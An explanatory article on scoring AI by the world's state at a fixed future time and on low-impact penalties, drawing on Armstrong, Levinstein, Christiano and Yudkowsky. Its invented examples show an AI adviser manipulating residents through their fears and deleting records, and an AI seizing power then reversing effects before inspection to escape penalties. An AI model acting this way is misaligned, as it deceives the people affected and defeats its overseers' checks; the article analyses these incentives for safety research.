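# Judging an AI's actions by the state of the world at a fixed future time

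## What does it mean to judge an AI by the state of the world at a fixed time?

Some rules for judging how well an AI has pursued its goal score the state of the world at a single future moment, which the designers choose in advance. Such a rule might award points if a finished bridge exists on 1 January, or deduct points if the world on that day differs too much from how it would have been without the AI. Earlier events affect the score only through the traces they leave on that day. Writers on AI safety have used these rules both to describe dangerous goals and to propose safer ones. They have also argued about what the rules leave out, including how an AI treats people before the chosen moment.

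### States and histories

A *state* is everything that is the case in the world at one moment, or a description of it. In practice the two are far apart, because nobody can write down everything, and a designer works with a description that lists some facts and omits the rest. A *history* is the whole sequence of states and actions up to a given time (some authors say "trajectory"). Suppose the world starts in state s_0, the AI takes action a_0, the world moves to s_1, and so on until the *fixed time* T, the moment at which somebody will examine the world. Then the history is

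h = (s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1, …, s_T)

and its last entry, s_T, is the *end state*.

A *utility function* gives each possible outcome a number, higher for better. When outcomes are uncertain, the AI compares plans by expected utility, which means multiplying each outcome's utility by its probability under the plan and adding up the results. This leaves open what counts as an outcome. An *end-state utility function*, written U(s_T), uses only facts about the end state. A utility function on histories, written U(h), may use anything in the sequence. U(s_T) is a special case of U(h) that ignores every entry but the last.

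Steven Byrnes's *Consequentialism & corrigibility* illustrates the difference with an example from Eliezer Yudkowsky. A restaurant customer pays a cent to swap a pineapple pizza for a mushroom one, then another cent to swap back, and keeps doing this. If all that matters is which pizza and how much money the customer ends up with, the cents are wasted. But perhaps the customer enjoys making the waiter run to and from the kitchen. In that case the cents paid for something the customer valued in the history of swaps rather than in the end result.

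Textbooks usually start by judging an AI on its history, meaning the whole sequence of world states. *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook on AI, defines a performance measure as something that "evaluates any given sequence of environment states". Their running example is a robot vacuum cleaner that earns one point for each clean square at each of 1,000 time steps, so its score is a sum over the whole run. Two different histories can still get the same score. Russell and Norvig note that a cleaner that does a mediocre job all the time can reach the same average cleanliness as one that works energetically but takes long breaks.

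A score on histories also doesn't have to be a sum. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) shows that a running total of rewards can represent preferences over trajectories if those preferences satisfy one axiom in addition to the standard axioms for expected utility. The paper uses an assumption of memorylessness to derive a more general score, in which each step adds its own reward and also multiplies the rewards that come after it. Such a score could, for example, halve all the rewards that follow a lie.

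End-state scoring is the other extreme. *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem*, a forum post on what consistent choice requires, uses a model in which the reward at every step is zero and the total value is U(s_T), which depends only on the state at the final time.

### Goal, penalty and verdict

Designers can put the end state to three different uses, and an objection to one of them may not touch the others.

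The most direct way is to make the end state the AI's goal, so that the AI tries to bring about whichever s_T has the highest score. Byrnes's example is "there will be lots of paperclips", since it is easy to rank possible worlds at some date by the number of paperclips in them. Yudkowsky's *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007) describes an imaginary device, the Outcome Pump, which contains a time machine and resets time unless a chosen outcome occurs. A man in a wheelchair, whose mother is trapped in a burning building, sets the device to favour futures in which she is farther from the building's centre. The gas main explodes and throws her body into the air, rapidly increasing the distance. Yudkowsky added a note in 2024 saying that the example is about the complexity of human values and that the device is not an AI, but it still illustrates a goal that specifies a physical fact and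 leaves open how to bring it about.

A designer can also give the AI some other goal and use the end state to measure side effects. The AI then loses points according to how much it has changed the world, and this deduction is called an *impact penalty*. The designer measures the change against a *baseline*, such as the world in which nobody ever switched the AI on. *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2017) considers calculating one version of the penalty from the state of the world at a single time, perhaps fifty years ahead.

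T can also be the moment when somebody asks the people affected whether they are satisfied. Their answers are a fact about the world at T, as much as a water level is, so a score based on them is still a U(s_T), even though the rule defers to human judgement and names no physical target. The Outcome Pump in Yudkowsky's story has a similar device, called the Emergency Regret Button. Any future in which the user presses it gets a huge negative value, which ought to rule out results that the user would hate, but a flaming beam crushes the user before he can reach the button.

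Russell and Norvig have a related worry, that an agent judging its own performance could reach a perfect score by deluding itself. They therefore want the score to depend on the environment and never on the agent's own opinion. Asking the people affected avoids this problem, but the AI could still influence their opinions, because those people are part of the environment it acts on.

### Why score the end state at all?

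Much of the appeal is that physical facts at a given date look objective. Two inspectors who disagree about ethics can still agree on whether a dam is standing and how much water is behind it, without knowing what the AI told anyone or why.

Judging a system by outcomes also appeals to people because it leaves the system free to choose its methods. People want a capable system partly because they do not know the best way to get what they want, and limiting it to a list of approved steps would lose that advantage. Russell and Norvig advise designers to build the measure "according to what one actually wants in the environment", and warn against basing it on ideas of how the agent should behave. They give the example of a vacuum cleaner scored on the amount of dirt it picks up in an eight-hour shift, which can score very well by sucking up the dirt, dumping it on the floor and sucking it up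 again.

Scoring only the floor at the end of the shift would give the robot no reason to pick up the same dirt repeatedly, since that leaves the floor no cleaner than picking it up once. But it would also allow the robot to leave the floor filthy until the last half hour. Russell and Norvig's solution, which awards one point for each clean square at each time step, avoids both problems but requires looking at the whole shift.

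Another, more theoretical attraction is that behaviour can refute the claim that an agent cares only about the end state. *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* shows that policies that reveal inconsistent preferences cannot be optimal for any values over final states, except in the trivial case where all final states are worth the same and every policy is optimal. At least in a small model, an observer could therefore tell that an agent was failing to pursue any end-state goal. Researchers dispute whether an AI that cares only about future states could ever accept correction from people.

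### The reservoir: an invented example

A small hypothetical town has to decide whether to build a reservoir. The council provides an AI adviser that talks with residents one at a time before they vote. The fixed time, T, is one year later.

In history A, the adviser accurately explains the cost of the reservoir and the odds of a drought. It also tells the residents that the town could instead repair its leaking water mains, which would save a good deal of water for less money. The residents argue about it, and a majority chooses the reservoir anyway. The town's computer system erases the conversations after ninety days under an ordinary privacy rule, and the adviser keeps no memory of them.

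In history B the adviser never mentions the mains. It works out what each resident is afraid of (a farmer once lost cattle in a dry summer, a couple has a newborn) and keeps bringing it up. A majority votes for the reservoir. That night the adviser deletes the conversations and its own memory of them.

At T, both histories have the same reservoir, holding the same amount of water, and the residents have the same opinions about it. Nobody has the idea of repairing the mains in mind, because everyone in A has forgotten it and no one in B ever thought of it. The town's files contain minutes, contracts and invoices, but no records of conversations.

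Write s_T^A and s_T^B for the two end states. The example stipulates that s_T^A = s_T^B. A function gives one output for one input, so

U(s_T^A) = U(s_T^B)

for every end-state utility function U. The argument does not rely on U being crude. A designer could add a thousand more variables, such as water quality, household debt and trust in the council, and as long as the two histories agree on them at T the scores stay equal. It also covers all three uses. If the goal is a working reservoir, A and B reach it equally. If there is an impact penalty, it compares the same end state with the same baseline and comes out the same. If the council surveys the residents at T, it gets the same answers.

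This problem differs from the one in the burning building. Yudkowsky's story ends with the mother dead, so a longer list of facts (alive, unhurt, not traumatised) would have lowered that outcome's score, even if he is right that such lists never seem to end. In the reservoir case, adding facts about the world at T would not separate A from B, because they differ only before T.

A score on histories can separate them easily, at least on paper. Let V(s_T) be the value of the end state, d(h) the number of residents whom the adviser deceived, and c a cost per deceived resident:

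U(h) = V(s_T) − c · d(h).

If the adviser deceived nobody in A and 400 people in B, then A scores 400c higher. The hard part is defining d(h), because somebody has to decide what counts as deception. Hiding the alternative fairly clearly counts, but dwelling on a farmer's real fear of drought may involve no false statement.

The problem is worse than equal scores suggest, because the two methods would rarely be equally effective in practice. Suppose honest advice leads to a reservoir with probability 0.7, and playing on people's fears raises this to 0.95. If the end state has a utility of 1 with the reservoir and 0 without it, the honest plan has an expected utility of 0.7 and the manipulative plan 0.95. An AI that maximises this score will choose the manipulative plan, even without any ill will towards the residents, because the calculation includes no penalty for manipulation. If surviving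 transcripts would make the residents angry, and their anger at time T would lower the score, the best plan will also include deleting the transcripts.

One could fairly object that the example is unrealistic, because real residents would remember some of what they heard and real computers keep backups. If "state" means everything, down to the last molecule, two such different years would hardly ever end in the same state. Much therefore depends on what a state includes. *Rewarding Behaviors*, a paper on planning problems in which rewards depend on the past, attaches to each state a formula that keeps track of the relevant history, which turns the problem into an ordinary one with rewards on states. If s_T for the town contained the line "the adviser hid an option: yes", the end states of A and B would differ and some U(s_T) would rank A higher. In a mathematical model the modeller writes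 that line and nobody can erase it, but in the town somebody would have to find out that the adviser had hidden the option, write it down, and keep the adviser away from the file for a year.

Byrnes, replying to a critic, explained that preferences can cover several dates and still be purely about future states. By his definition, this is true of someone who cares what the universe is like in both 3000 AD and 4000 AD, provided that moments during the course of action play no big role in the decision. So a council that inspects the reservoir after one year, five years and twenty years is still using end-state scoring.

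A later inspection would not catch the adviser either. *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* assumes that the current state and action determine the next state. A and B are in the same state after one year, so under this assumption they also match after five years and after twenty if everyone acts the same way from then on. People with the same memories and opinions have no reason to act differently. Adding chance changes little, because the same state then leads to the same probabilities. Only an earlier inspection, such as one during the conversations, could reveal a difference between A and B, and a score that depends on such moments is already partly a score on the history.

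One question is how much evidence of an AI's actions would remain in a real end state, and whether an AI that gains from erasing that evidence would leave any. Another is what makes the influence in B illegitimate, given that the residents of both towns end up wanting the same reservoir. A comparison with another course of events, or a score on the whole history, can repair the rule only if somebody can answer the second question well enough to write the answer down.

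## How can low impact be computed from the world at a later time?

An impact penalty requires a number for how much an AI has changed the world, and Armstrong and Levinstein propose several ways to calculate one. They begin with goals that sound harmless, such as filtering spam, which a very powerful AI could achieve by shutting down the internet. They would have the AI do its task while leaving the rest of the world roughly as it would have been anyway, rather than list every disaster it must avoid.

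Stuart Armstrong had sketched the idea in 2012 in *The mathematics of reduced impact*, a post on the forum LessWrong asking readers for mathematical help. Someone playing chess against the computer Deep Blue can't predict the moves but knows how the game will end, because Deep Blue's goal is the most important fact about it. Armstrong reasoned that, conversely, if an AI has little impact, knowing its goal, or even that it exists, should help you little in predicting the future.

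### The score and the baseline

In Armstrong and Levinstein's scheme the AI maximises

U = u − μR

where u is an ordinary utility function for the task, R is the penalty for impact, and μ (the Greek letter mu) is a number that sets how heavily impact counts.

The function u has an upper bound. Without one, the AI could make up for any penalty by doing more of the task. In Armstrong's 2012 example, utility rises with each paperclip up to a thousand and then stays flat. The designers should also make a score near the maximum fairly easy to reach, so that drastic measures would add little. An AI that is 99.9% sure it has made its thousand paperclips could still become slightly surer by seizing the factory and guarding it, so the penalty has to outweigh the value of that last 0.1%.

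Armstrong and Levinstein write X for the event that the AI comes on and ¬X ("not X") for the event that it stays off, which is their baseline. P(A|X) is the probability of A given that the AI is on. Probabilities given ¬X only make sense if ¬X could happen, so they imagine the start signal travelling along a wire through an unstable gas that has a tiny chance of blocking it. They also suggest sealing the AI in a box so that people outside cannot see whether it is running, because knowing that it was on would itself make the two worlds differ. They mention in a footnote the complication that designers who found the AI off would probably just try again.

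Some invented numbers show how the score works. Let u run from 0 to 1, and suppose the AI has three options:

| Plan | u | R | U if μ = 0.1 | U if μ = 10 | U if μ = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Modest plan | 0.6 | 0.01 | 0.599 | 0.5 | −0.4 |
| Takeover | 1 | 0.9 | 0.91 | −8 | −89 |

With μ = 10 the AI chooses the modest plan, because that plan scores 0.6 − 10 × 0.01 = 0.5 and the takeover scores 1 − 10 × 0.9 = −8. With μ = 0.1 it takes over, and with μ = 100 it does nothing. It chooses the modest plan for any μ between about 0.45 and 60, which is a wide range. But the table assumes the values of R, and the hard part is finding a formula that gives 0.9 to a takeover and 0.01 to a modest plan.

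Researchers still use much the same comparison. According to *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026), the baseline in work on side effects is often a world in which the agent takes no action.

### Twenty billion questions

Every action changes the world physically. If the AI runs, particles end up in different places, and the differences spread. Comparing worlds in full detail is therefore useless, because any fully described world either contains the running AI, and so has probability zero given ¬X, or doesn't, and so has probability zero given X.

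Armstrong and Levinstein's first solution is *coarse-graining*, which means treating states as the same when they agree on a chosen list of variables. Their examples include the air pressure in Dhaka, the average night-time brightness at the South Pole, the rotation speed of Jupiter's moon Io and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. They think that constraining a superintelligent AI would take millions or billions of such variables. Each world w then has a list of values V_w, and all the worlds with the same list form one cell. The penalty is the largest change in the probability of any cell:

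R = max_w |P(V_w|X) − P(V_w|¬X)|

Suppose the only variable is whether the town with the AI adviser builds its reservoir, and the probability without the adviser is 0.6. An honest adviser who raises the probability to 0.7 has a penalty of R = 0.1. A manipulative adviser who plays on people's fears and raises it to 0.95 has R = 0.35. The second penalty is larger only because the manipulation changed the probability more, and an honest adviser who raised it to 0.95 would get the same penalty.

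The AI estimates the probabilities itself, so nobody has to measure the billions of variables. The variables can also be defined roughly. "The Shanghai closing numbers" could mean whatever signal comes down a certain wire, even in worlds where the exchange no longer exists and the wire carries noise. The designers have to leave out anything tied too closely to X, such as the AI's own electricity consumption. An AI that already controlled the world could set every variable to any value it liked, so Armstrong and Levinstein intend the penalty to deter it before it takes control.

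The formula detects an AI that makes one particular outcome very likely, but it misses one that replaces a wide range of possible futures with an equally wide range of others. Suppose that without the AI, probability is spread evenly over a million cells, so each has probability 0.000001. If the AI takes over, probability is spread evenly over a million entirely different cells, and none of the earlier futures is still possible. Yet each cell's probability has changed by only 0.000001, so R = 0.000001, and with μ = 10 the takeover scores 0.99999. Adding variables makes the problem worse, because it divides the same probability among more cells.

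In a 2012 post, Armstrong suggested adding up the differences over all cells, and Armstrong and Levinstein say that "softer" versions of the maximum could also work. Halving this sum gives a number between 0 (the same probabilities) and 1 (no overlap), and the takeover above gets 1. But when there are many variables, the sum errs in the opposite direction and can overstate impact. Suppose there are a billion independent yes-or-no variables, and the AI shifts the probability of each from 0.5 to 0.5001. No single change matters much, but the halved sum is about 0.998, nearly the same as for a total takeover.

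Naiff and Goel's review of the field, *Low-impact agency* (2023), gives a version that compares the values of the variables directly. One option is to measure the expected size of the largest gap in any variable between the actual world and the baseline. A takeover that doubled the air pressure in Dhaka would then register no matter how many cells there were. But the designers would need a common scale, and so would have to decide how much air pressure is equivalent to a point on the stock exchange. They would also have to allow for luck, because two worlds without the AI can differ a good deal by chance.

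A larger difficulty is that the list of variables has to reflect what people care about, which the low-impact approach was meant to avoid specifying. Naiff and Goel repeat Armstrong's argument against choosing the variables by physical size instead. Suppose the AI works out that its actions have slightly unbalanced the Earth, and that over a billion years this will shift the orbits of the planets. Measured by displaced mass, killing every human being would be trivial in comparison.

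Naiff and Goel still think this is easier than teaching an AI human values in full. People who disagree about whether an invasion is good can agree that it is a major event. If they disagree about that too, the designers can be cautious and count an act as high-impact when anyone considers it so.

### Importance, detection and shape

Another of Armstrong and Levinstein's measures asks how much difference it makes to know that the AI is on. Take a large set of utility functions u′, chosen to represent everything people might care about, and a large set of facts F about the world. Then

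R = max |E(u′|S, X) − E(u′|S, ¬X)|

where E is the expected value and the maximum runs over every u′ and every selection S of facts from F. If some utility function in the set concerns the survival of coral reefs, and learning that the AI is on makes the reefs' prospects look much worse, R is large. Since doubling all the numbers in a utility function leaves the preferences it represents unchanged, the designers would have to put every u′ on a common scale before comparing them.

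One variation in Armstrong's 2012 post compares the importance of different facts. In an ordinary year, who becomes the next US president matters more than whether some complicated pattern of lights and sounds could take control of a human mind. If an AI were about to seize the world, the second fact would matter more, since the AI could exploit the weakness and the election might never take place. A low-impact AI should leave the relative importance of such facts unchanged. Armstrong thought this approach could be very powerful, but he had no clear way to measure importance.

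Armstrong and Levinstein also try defining low impact as being hard to detect. If someone lived in nineteenth-century London and left no trace, so that nobody with all of today's evidence could tell whether they had existed, they probably had very little impact. To turn this into a formula, the AI imagines an ideal reasoner with unlimited computing power who examines a slice of the future, perhaps 50 years on, and tries to work out whether the AI was ever on. Such a reasoner might always succeed if it saw everything. Armstrong and Levinstein therefore ask what fraction ρ of the data, picked at random, it would need. Writing g^ρ for that sample and b for the background information, they define R as the smallest ρ for which the expected value of

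P(g^ρ|X, b) / P(g^ρ|¬X, b)

or of the same ratio turned upside down, exceeds 10. A ratio of 10 means that the data are ten times as probable if the AI was on. They admit that the threshold is somewhat arbitrary.

As printed, this formula penalizes a low-impact AI more than a high-impact one. Suppose the reasoner would need 80% of the data to detect a discreet AI and 0.1% to detect one that had paved over the continents. Then R is 0.8 for the first AI and 0.001 for the second, and with μ = 10 they lose 8 points and 0.01 points. Armstrong and Levinstein clearly intend the reverse, since they describe R as the amount of information needed for detection. Using 1 − ρ as the penalty fixes this, giving 0.2 for the first AI and 0.999 for the second.

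The threshold is also less strict than it looks, because it applies to an average. If a sample has a 1% chance of including a clue with a ratio of 1,000, and the ratio is otherwise about 1, the average is nearly 11, even though 99 out of 100 samples would reveal nothing. Penalizing detectable traces gives the AI a reason to erase them, including traces of manipulation.

The last approach compares only the shape of the two probability distributions, meaning their averages, spread and number of peaks, without matching up worlds. Without a powerful AI, many futures are possible, whereas an AI pursuing one goal would presumably concentrate probability on a few. But the shape doesn't depend on what those futures contain, so ten equally likely futures in which people flourish have the same shape as ten equally likely futures without people. Armstrong and Levinstein themselves worry that an AI could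 produce a distribution that looks formally similar but hides a world optimised for its goal.

The standard measure of the gap between two distributions, Kullback-Leibler divergence, fails here for a simple reason. For distributions P and Q it is

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(w) log(P(w)/Q(w))

and it becomes infinite if P allows something to which Q gives probability zero. Given ¬X, the AI is certainly off, and given X it is certainly on, so each distribution rules out what the other requires. The divergence is infinite for an AI that makes one paperclip and for an AI that conquers the Earth. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest looking for a measure that stays finite, and mention a family called bounded Bregman divergences, but leave open whether it would work. A finite value would not be enough anyway. The halved sum of differences never exceeds 1, but applied to fully detailed worlds it equals 1 for every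 plan, so it can't help the AI choose between them.

In all these versions, the AI calculates R using its own model of the world. Armstrong and Levinstein worry about what happens if the AI modifies that model. An AI committed to low impact should want to stay that way, but they do not find this argument fully reassuring, because a careless definition of R might let the AI change the penalty by changing how it processes its inputs. Naiff and Goel note that an AI could also lower its penalty by falsely believing that it was having little impact.

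### Breakfast, hurricanes and the seizure of power

Some large effects should not count. In one of Armstrong and Levinstein's examples, an AI makes breakfast on election day for a capricious voter. Partly because he has apricots instead of biscuits, he votes for Alice instead of Bob, and Alice wins by that one vote. The breakfast changed who governs, but in an election that close almost anything could have done so. Armstrong and Levinstein conclude that R should depend on what the AI could predict beforehand. If the AI gave Alice a 0.5 probability of winning whichever breakfast it served, the breakfast adds nothing to R.

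The order of the calculation therefore matters, as Armstrong explained in 2012. The AI should estimate the probability of an outcome given X, estimate it again given ¬X, and only then subtract. Suppose it knows that switching it on will move some future hurricane, but not where to. Each town's risk is the same with and without the AI, so the differences are zero. If the AI directly estimated how different the two worlds would be, it would get a large number, because it knows the hurricane will strike somewhere else.

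In the comments under the post, Eliezer Yudkowsky objected that small physical disturbances grow into large ones (the butterfly effect). He argued that an AI with a large penalty for changing the world would use nanotechnology on a massive scale to cancel its own butterfly effects and force the world back onto the path it would otherwise have taken. He called the proposal "an obvious recipe for building something that will exert lots and lots of power."

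Paul Christiano, who had helped Armstrong with the post, replied that the AI can always do nothing. If u lies between 0 and 1, the AI will never accept a penalty above 1, so the designers only need a measure that reliably gives massive nanotechnology a penalty of at least 1. He also doubted that butterfly effects would register. For example, suppose a hurricane happens if an odd number of a million separate events occur. If even one of those events is a fair coin toss, the chance of a hurricane is 50% whatever the AI does to the others.

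This deals with disturbances that the AI can't foresee, but the commenter wedrifid described one that it could. Someone asks an AI, built only to answer questions, whether a computer program will ever halt. The AI predicts that "yes" would prove a theorem, which would lead to new physics and then to a new source of energy and great social change. It also predicts that refusing to answer would show people how important the answer is. Every option has large, predictable effects, so the AI decides to take drastic action to limit them. Another commenter pointed out that the designers could let a random fault produce a blank answer now and then. If people then react to a refusal as they would to a fault, refusing carries no penalty.

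That makes refusal safe, but another plan may score higher. Suppose the answer is worth u = 1, and giving it would change the world enough for R = 0.3 at the fixed time T. With μ = 10, simply answering scores −2 and refusing scores 0. But suppose the AI could answer, quietly take control of enough of the world to reverse the consequences, and withdraw before T, leaving R = 0.02. That plan scores 0.8, so an AI that maximises U would choose it. On these numbers Yudkowsky is right, because a penalty on the end state rewards the AI for using power and then reversing the effects.

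Armstrong's answer was to use the largest deviation at any moment instead of the deviation at a single time, so that an AI that seized the world and later restored it would still be penalized for the seizure. If R reached 0.9 while the AI was in control, the plan above would score −8. This removes the incentive to restore the world afterwards, but it makes the score depend on the history. By contrast, *All's Well That Ends Well*, a later paper on penalties of this kind, proves that the size of its penalty depends only on the agent's final impact.

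A seizure of power that the AI had fully reversed by the end would cost it nothing under such a rule.

Armstrong also wanted variables that small disturbances would change unpredictably but that large ones would shift in a predictable direction. The level of the Dow Jones share index might be a poor choice, because the AI could predict how its company's test results would move the market, and it would then do nothing. The index's volatility might be harder to predict. He admitted there might be too few suitable variables to cover every kind of misbehaviour, but said he wouldn't know where to start looking for a loophole in a few million constraints. One commenter was not reassured, and quoted the computer scientist C.A.R. Hoare's remark that designers can make software so simple that it obviously has no deficiencies, or so complicated that it has no obvious ones.

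### Setting μ

Even with a good measure of R, the designers still have to choose μ. They would naturally start with a value so large that the AI does nothing, then lower it until the AI does something useful. Armstrong and Levinstein doubt that this is safe, because the designers might lower μ a million times without effect and then, on the next step, skip the useful range and enter the dangerous one.

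Changing one number in the earlier table shows how this could happen. Suppose the takeover still has u = 1 and R = 0.9, but the modest plan has R = 0.6 instead of 0.01. As μ decreases, the takeover starts to beat doing nothing at about μ = 1.11, while the modest plan does so only at μ = 1. The takeover already scores higher than the modest plan by then, so no value of μ makes the modest plan the best choice. With these utilities, a safe range of μ exists only if the modest plan's R is below 0.54.

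A harmless plan could easily have a high R. Armstrong and Levinstein point out that an action might make the news merely because an AI took it, and so influence economic policy, philosophy and the future development of AI. Naiff and Goel add that the designers might not recognise the safe range when they reached it, because the AI could foresee long-term effects that the designers could not.

*RLVP* (2026) describes an experiment that offers a loose parallel to setting μ too high. AI agents were trained with a reward for completing a task and a penalty for breaking rules along the way. With only the penalty, task success fell to zero in every run, because the agents settled into avoiding penalties without doing anything useful. The penalty was for breaking rules and involved no comparison to a world without the agent, so the result bears only on the balance between task and penalty.

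The reservoir reveals a further problem, which is that the penalty also counts the effect the designers want. Let p be the probability that the town builds the reservoir, with p = 0.6 if the adviser does nothing, and suppose again that this is the only variable. An adviser that raises p has an expected score of

p − μ(p − 0.6)

No value of μ makes honest advice the single best plan. If μ is above 1, every increase in p lowers the score, so the adviser does nothing. If μ is below 1, every increase in p raises the score, so the adviser exploits people's fears to raise p to 0.95. If μ is exactly 1, all the plans get the same score.

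### Letting the wanted effect through

Designers could exempt the effect they want from the penalty, but they have to decide where the exemption ends. If an AI cures cancer, its designers presumably want patients to notice that they are well and the death rate to fall. An AI penalised for every change might try to keep the death rate unchanged by letting other people die. Yet if the designers exempt everything that follows from the cure, they also exempt the damage from a cure that spreads out of control and destroys other living things.

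Armstrong and Levinstein's simplest exemption covers the AI's output. If the AI sends a message O, the penalty compares worlds that contain the same message:

R = max_w |P(V_w|X, O) − P(V_w|¬X, O)|

For this to work, the message must be possible without the AI, so a backup system sends a random message whenever the AI is off. The AI is then penalized for anything it does by other routes, such as escaping from its box, but not for the effects of the message. Armstrong and Levinstein acknowledge that the message can still be very dangerous. The town's adviser can influence people only through conversation, so the exemption would cover all its manipulation.

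Armstrong and Levinstein also suggest exempting a chosen result from the penalty. Suppose the AI recommends one of a thousand stocks, and if the AI is off, a random process picks one instead. A year later, if the chosen stock has outperformed all the others, the owners announce that the advice was good. The penalty compares only worlds in which they make this announcement. Without the AI, that happens one time in a thousand, so such a world is unlikely but otherwise ordinary, and a low-impact AI must keep the world close to it. Armstrong and Levinstein call the AI a "probability pump" because it makes an outcome that could have happened anyway much more likely. The penalty does not count this increase in probability. If the town's council exempted the building of the reservoir in the same way, the adviser could raise its chance from 0.6 to 0.95 without penalty, and fear-mongering would be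 penalized only if it left other traces in the chosen variables.

One proposal uses two low-impact AIs, Alice and Bob, to aim a laser at an asteroid heading for Earth. A single low-impact AI would refuse, since saving the Earth is a very large impact, so the designers make each AI consider only worlds in which the other is off. Alice works out the horizontal coordinate. In the worlds she considers, nobody supplies the vertical one, so the laser misses and her answer changes very little. Bob supplies the vertical coordinate for the same reason. Both AIs are in fact on, so the laser hits. Neither has any reason to hide something dangerous in its coordinate or to escape, because that would have a large impact even with the other AI off.

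The arrangement depends on neither AI finding out about the other. If Alice and Bob were robots that could meet, each would have to explain away the evidence of the other, and Armstrong and Levinstein expect their behaviour would become undefined. They consider having each AI learn a general concept of low impact from worlds where the other is off, and apply it when both are on. But a rule under which nothing happens while the other AI is off, and a nuclear war starts if it is on, also counts as low impact in those worlds. Armstrong and Levinstein would like to exclude such contrived rules, but say they know of no easy way to tell them apart from natural ones.

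## Which time should be chosen, and what escapes it?

An end-state penalty needs a date as well as a formula. Designers could set the date a day, a year or a century ahead, and the choice can change which plan the AI prefers.

Suppose the town votes against the reservoir and has an AI repair its leaking mains instead. The AI could inject a cheap sealant, which would stop the leaks immediately but poison the groundwater from the thirtieth year onwards. It could cut off a whole district's water on the first morning, work quickly in the empty pipes and reconnect everyone after six months. Or it could make a careful repair whose only side effect is permanently moving a footpath. In the invented numbers below, R excludes the leaks themselves, μ (the weight on impact) is 10, and each cell gives the score u − 10R with R in brackets.

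| Plan | u | One day | One year | One century |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap sealant | 0.9 | 0.8 (0.01) | 0.8 (0.01) | −4.1 (0.5) |
| Six-month shut-off | 0.95 | −3.05 (0.4) | 0.85 (0.01) | 0.95 (0) |
| Careful repair | 0.6 | 0.4 (0.02) | 0.4 (0.02) | 0.4 (0.02) |

The AI chooses the sealant if T is one day away, and the shut-off if T is one year or a century away. It never chooses the careful repair, because the repair's small effect is still there on every date. It would choose the repair if it had to use the largest R of the three dates.

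The sealant is already in the pipes on the first evening, but a check after one day would detect it only if somebody had thought to include sealant in the list of variables that determines the penalty. An early date also rewards postponing harm. If the new pipes were going to burst in month eleven and the inspection were at one year, the AI could avoid the penalty by making them last two months longer.

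The difficulty with a late date is chaos. Naiff and Goel give the example of lifting a finger, which could disturb the weather, delay a conception by seconds and so lead to the birth of a different person. The penalty leaves such effects out because the AI can't predict them, but over a long enough period, effects that were quite predictable at first also become unpredictable, so the penalty leaves them out too.

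For example, suppose the AI's plan closes the town's only school, which would otherwise have stayed open. Suppose also that in each decade the town has a one-in-four chance of gaining a school if it has none, or of losing the one it has. The difference the closure makes to the probability of having a school is 1 at the start and halves every decade, so after a century it is about 0.001. With μ = 10, the AI loses 0.01 points for the closure, although children may have gone without a school for decades.

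Arbital's *Low impact*, an entry in an online encyclopedia, describes another way for an AI to exploit chaos. If anything the AI does will move all the atoms in the atmosphere, it might as well move them to wherever best serves its goal. This gets around a penalty that counts displaced atoms. A comparison of probabilities would detect the steering, provided that T came before the AI's predictions became unreliable.

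### Before and after the inspection

Whatever date is chosen, the test misses what happens before it. A commenter under *Reduced impact AI no back channels*, another of Armstrong's posts, imagined an AI that runs amok for 49 years and spends the fiftieth putting everything back. Armstrong replied that this would be an enormous job, because the AI would have to reproduce 49 years of art and engineering, create people with false memories, and replace the light that had already left for other stars. It could catch the light with mirrors, but then it would have to hide the mirrors. The commenter answered that the AI, whose task in the post was to deal with a comet, might let the comet break up into a dust cloud that hid the Earth, so that it would only have to fake the Earth.

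Smaller harms take much less work to cover up. An AI that has cut off a district's water can reconnect it by opening a few valves, and the residents' memories of the dry months affect the penalty only if those memories are on the list.

The commenter also suggested inspecting the world twice, at fifty years and at sixty. Armstrong proposed covering the whole period between, which would catch a burst of activity that died down before the second inspection. They also discussed starting much earlier. Armstrong had chosen fifty years so that no trace of the AI's box would remain to show that the AI had been on, but he would accept an earlier date if something destroyed the box thoroughly.

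He had tried that in an earlier post, *Domesticating reduced impact AIs*, where the region examined starts two hours later and a cloud of antimatter surrounds the AI. A commenter pointed out that the cloud would also stop anyone from fetching the paperclip.

An AI that cares only about T is also indifferent to what happens afterwards. In a comment on Armstrong's 2012 post, Christiano proposed using this indifference by counting only changes outside a sealed box during the next hour. After thirty minutes, the operators would shred everything in the box except one register holding the AI's answer, which they would read once the hour was over.

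This resolves wedrifid's question about a halting program. During the hour, the answer stays in the register and changes nothing outside, so the AI has no reason to prevent the answer's later effects. But it also has no reason to avoid harmful consequences. Christiano admitted that the AI could choose its answer maliciously, and was very sceptical that this could be prevented. He also doubted that anyone could define the inside of the box, or the hour, for an AI.

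The arrangement makes the AI much less useful. Christiano said the question was what anyone could safely do with such limited functionality. The AI could answer questions, but it couldn't repair a water main, because that work takes place outside the box. Another commenter asked whether the penalty added anything to a one-hour goal, a short output and the destruction of the computer. Christiano described the penalty as a formal version of "stay in the box", since an AI that wanted a reward within the hour might otherwise break out and kill everyone to get it.

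### Three baselines

Later researchers mostly studied reinforcement learning, in which an agent receives a numerical reward after each action and learns to collect as much as it can. The designers can then subtract a penalty at every step, so they don't have to pick one date. The agents of Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, receive

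r(s_t, a_t) − β · d(s_{t+1}; s′_{t+1})

where r is the reward for the task, d is the distance between the new state and a baseline state s′, and β has the same role as μ.

Naiff and Goel distinguish three baselines. The *initial-state baseline* is the world as it was when the agent started. The *initial-inaction baseline* is the world as it would be by now if the agent had never acted, which is close to Armstrong and Levinstein's world with the AI off. The *future-inaction baseline* is the world as it would become if the agent did nothing from now on, with its past actions left in place. Krakovna and colleagues use a version called stepwise inaction, which makes a new comparison for each action.

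Krakovna and colleagues tested these ideas in gridworlds, small boards on which an agent moves one square at a time. In one, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry customer, and the agent's job is to reach a goal square. Nobody can restore the starting state once the customer has eaten the sushi, so an agent with the initial-state baseline may have a reason to take the sushi off the belt. The researchers call this *interference*.

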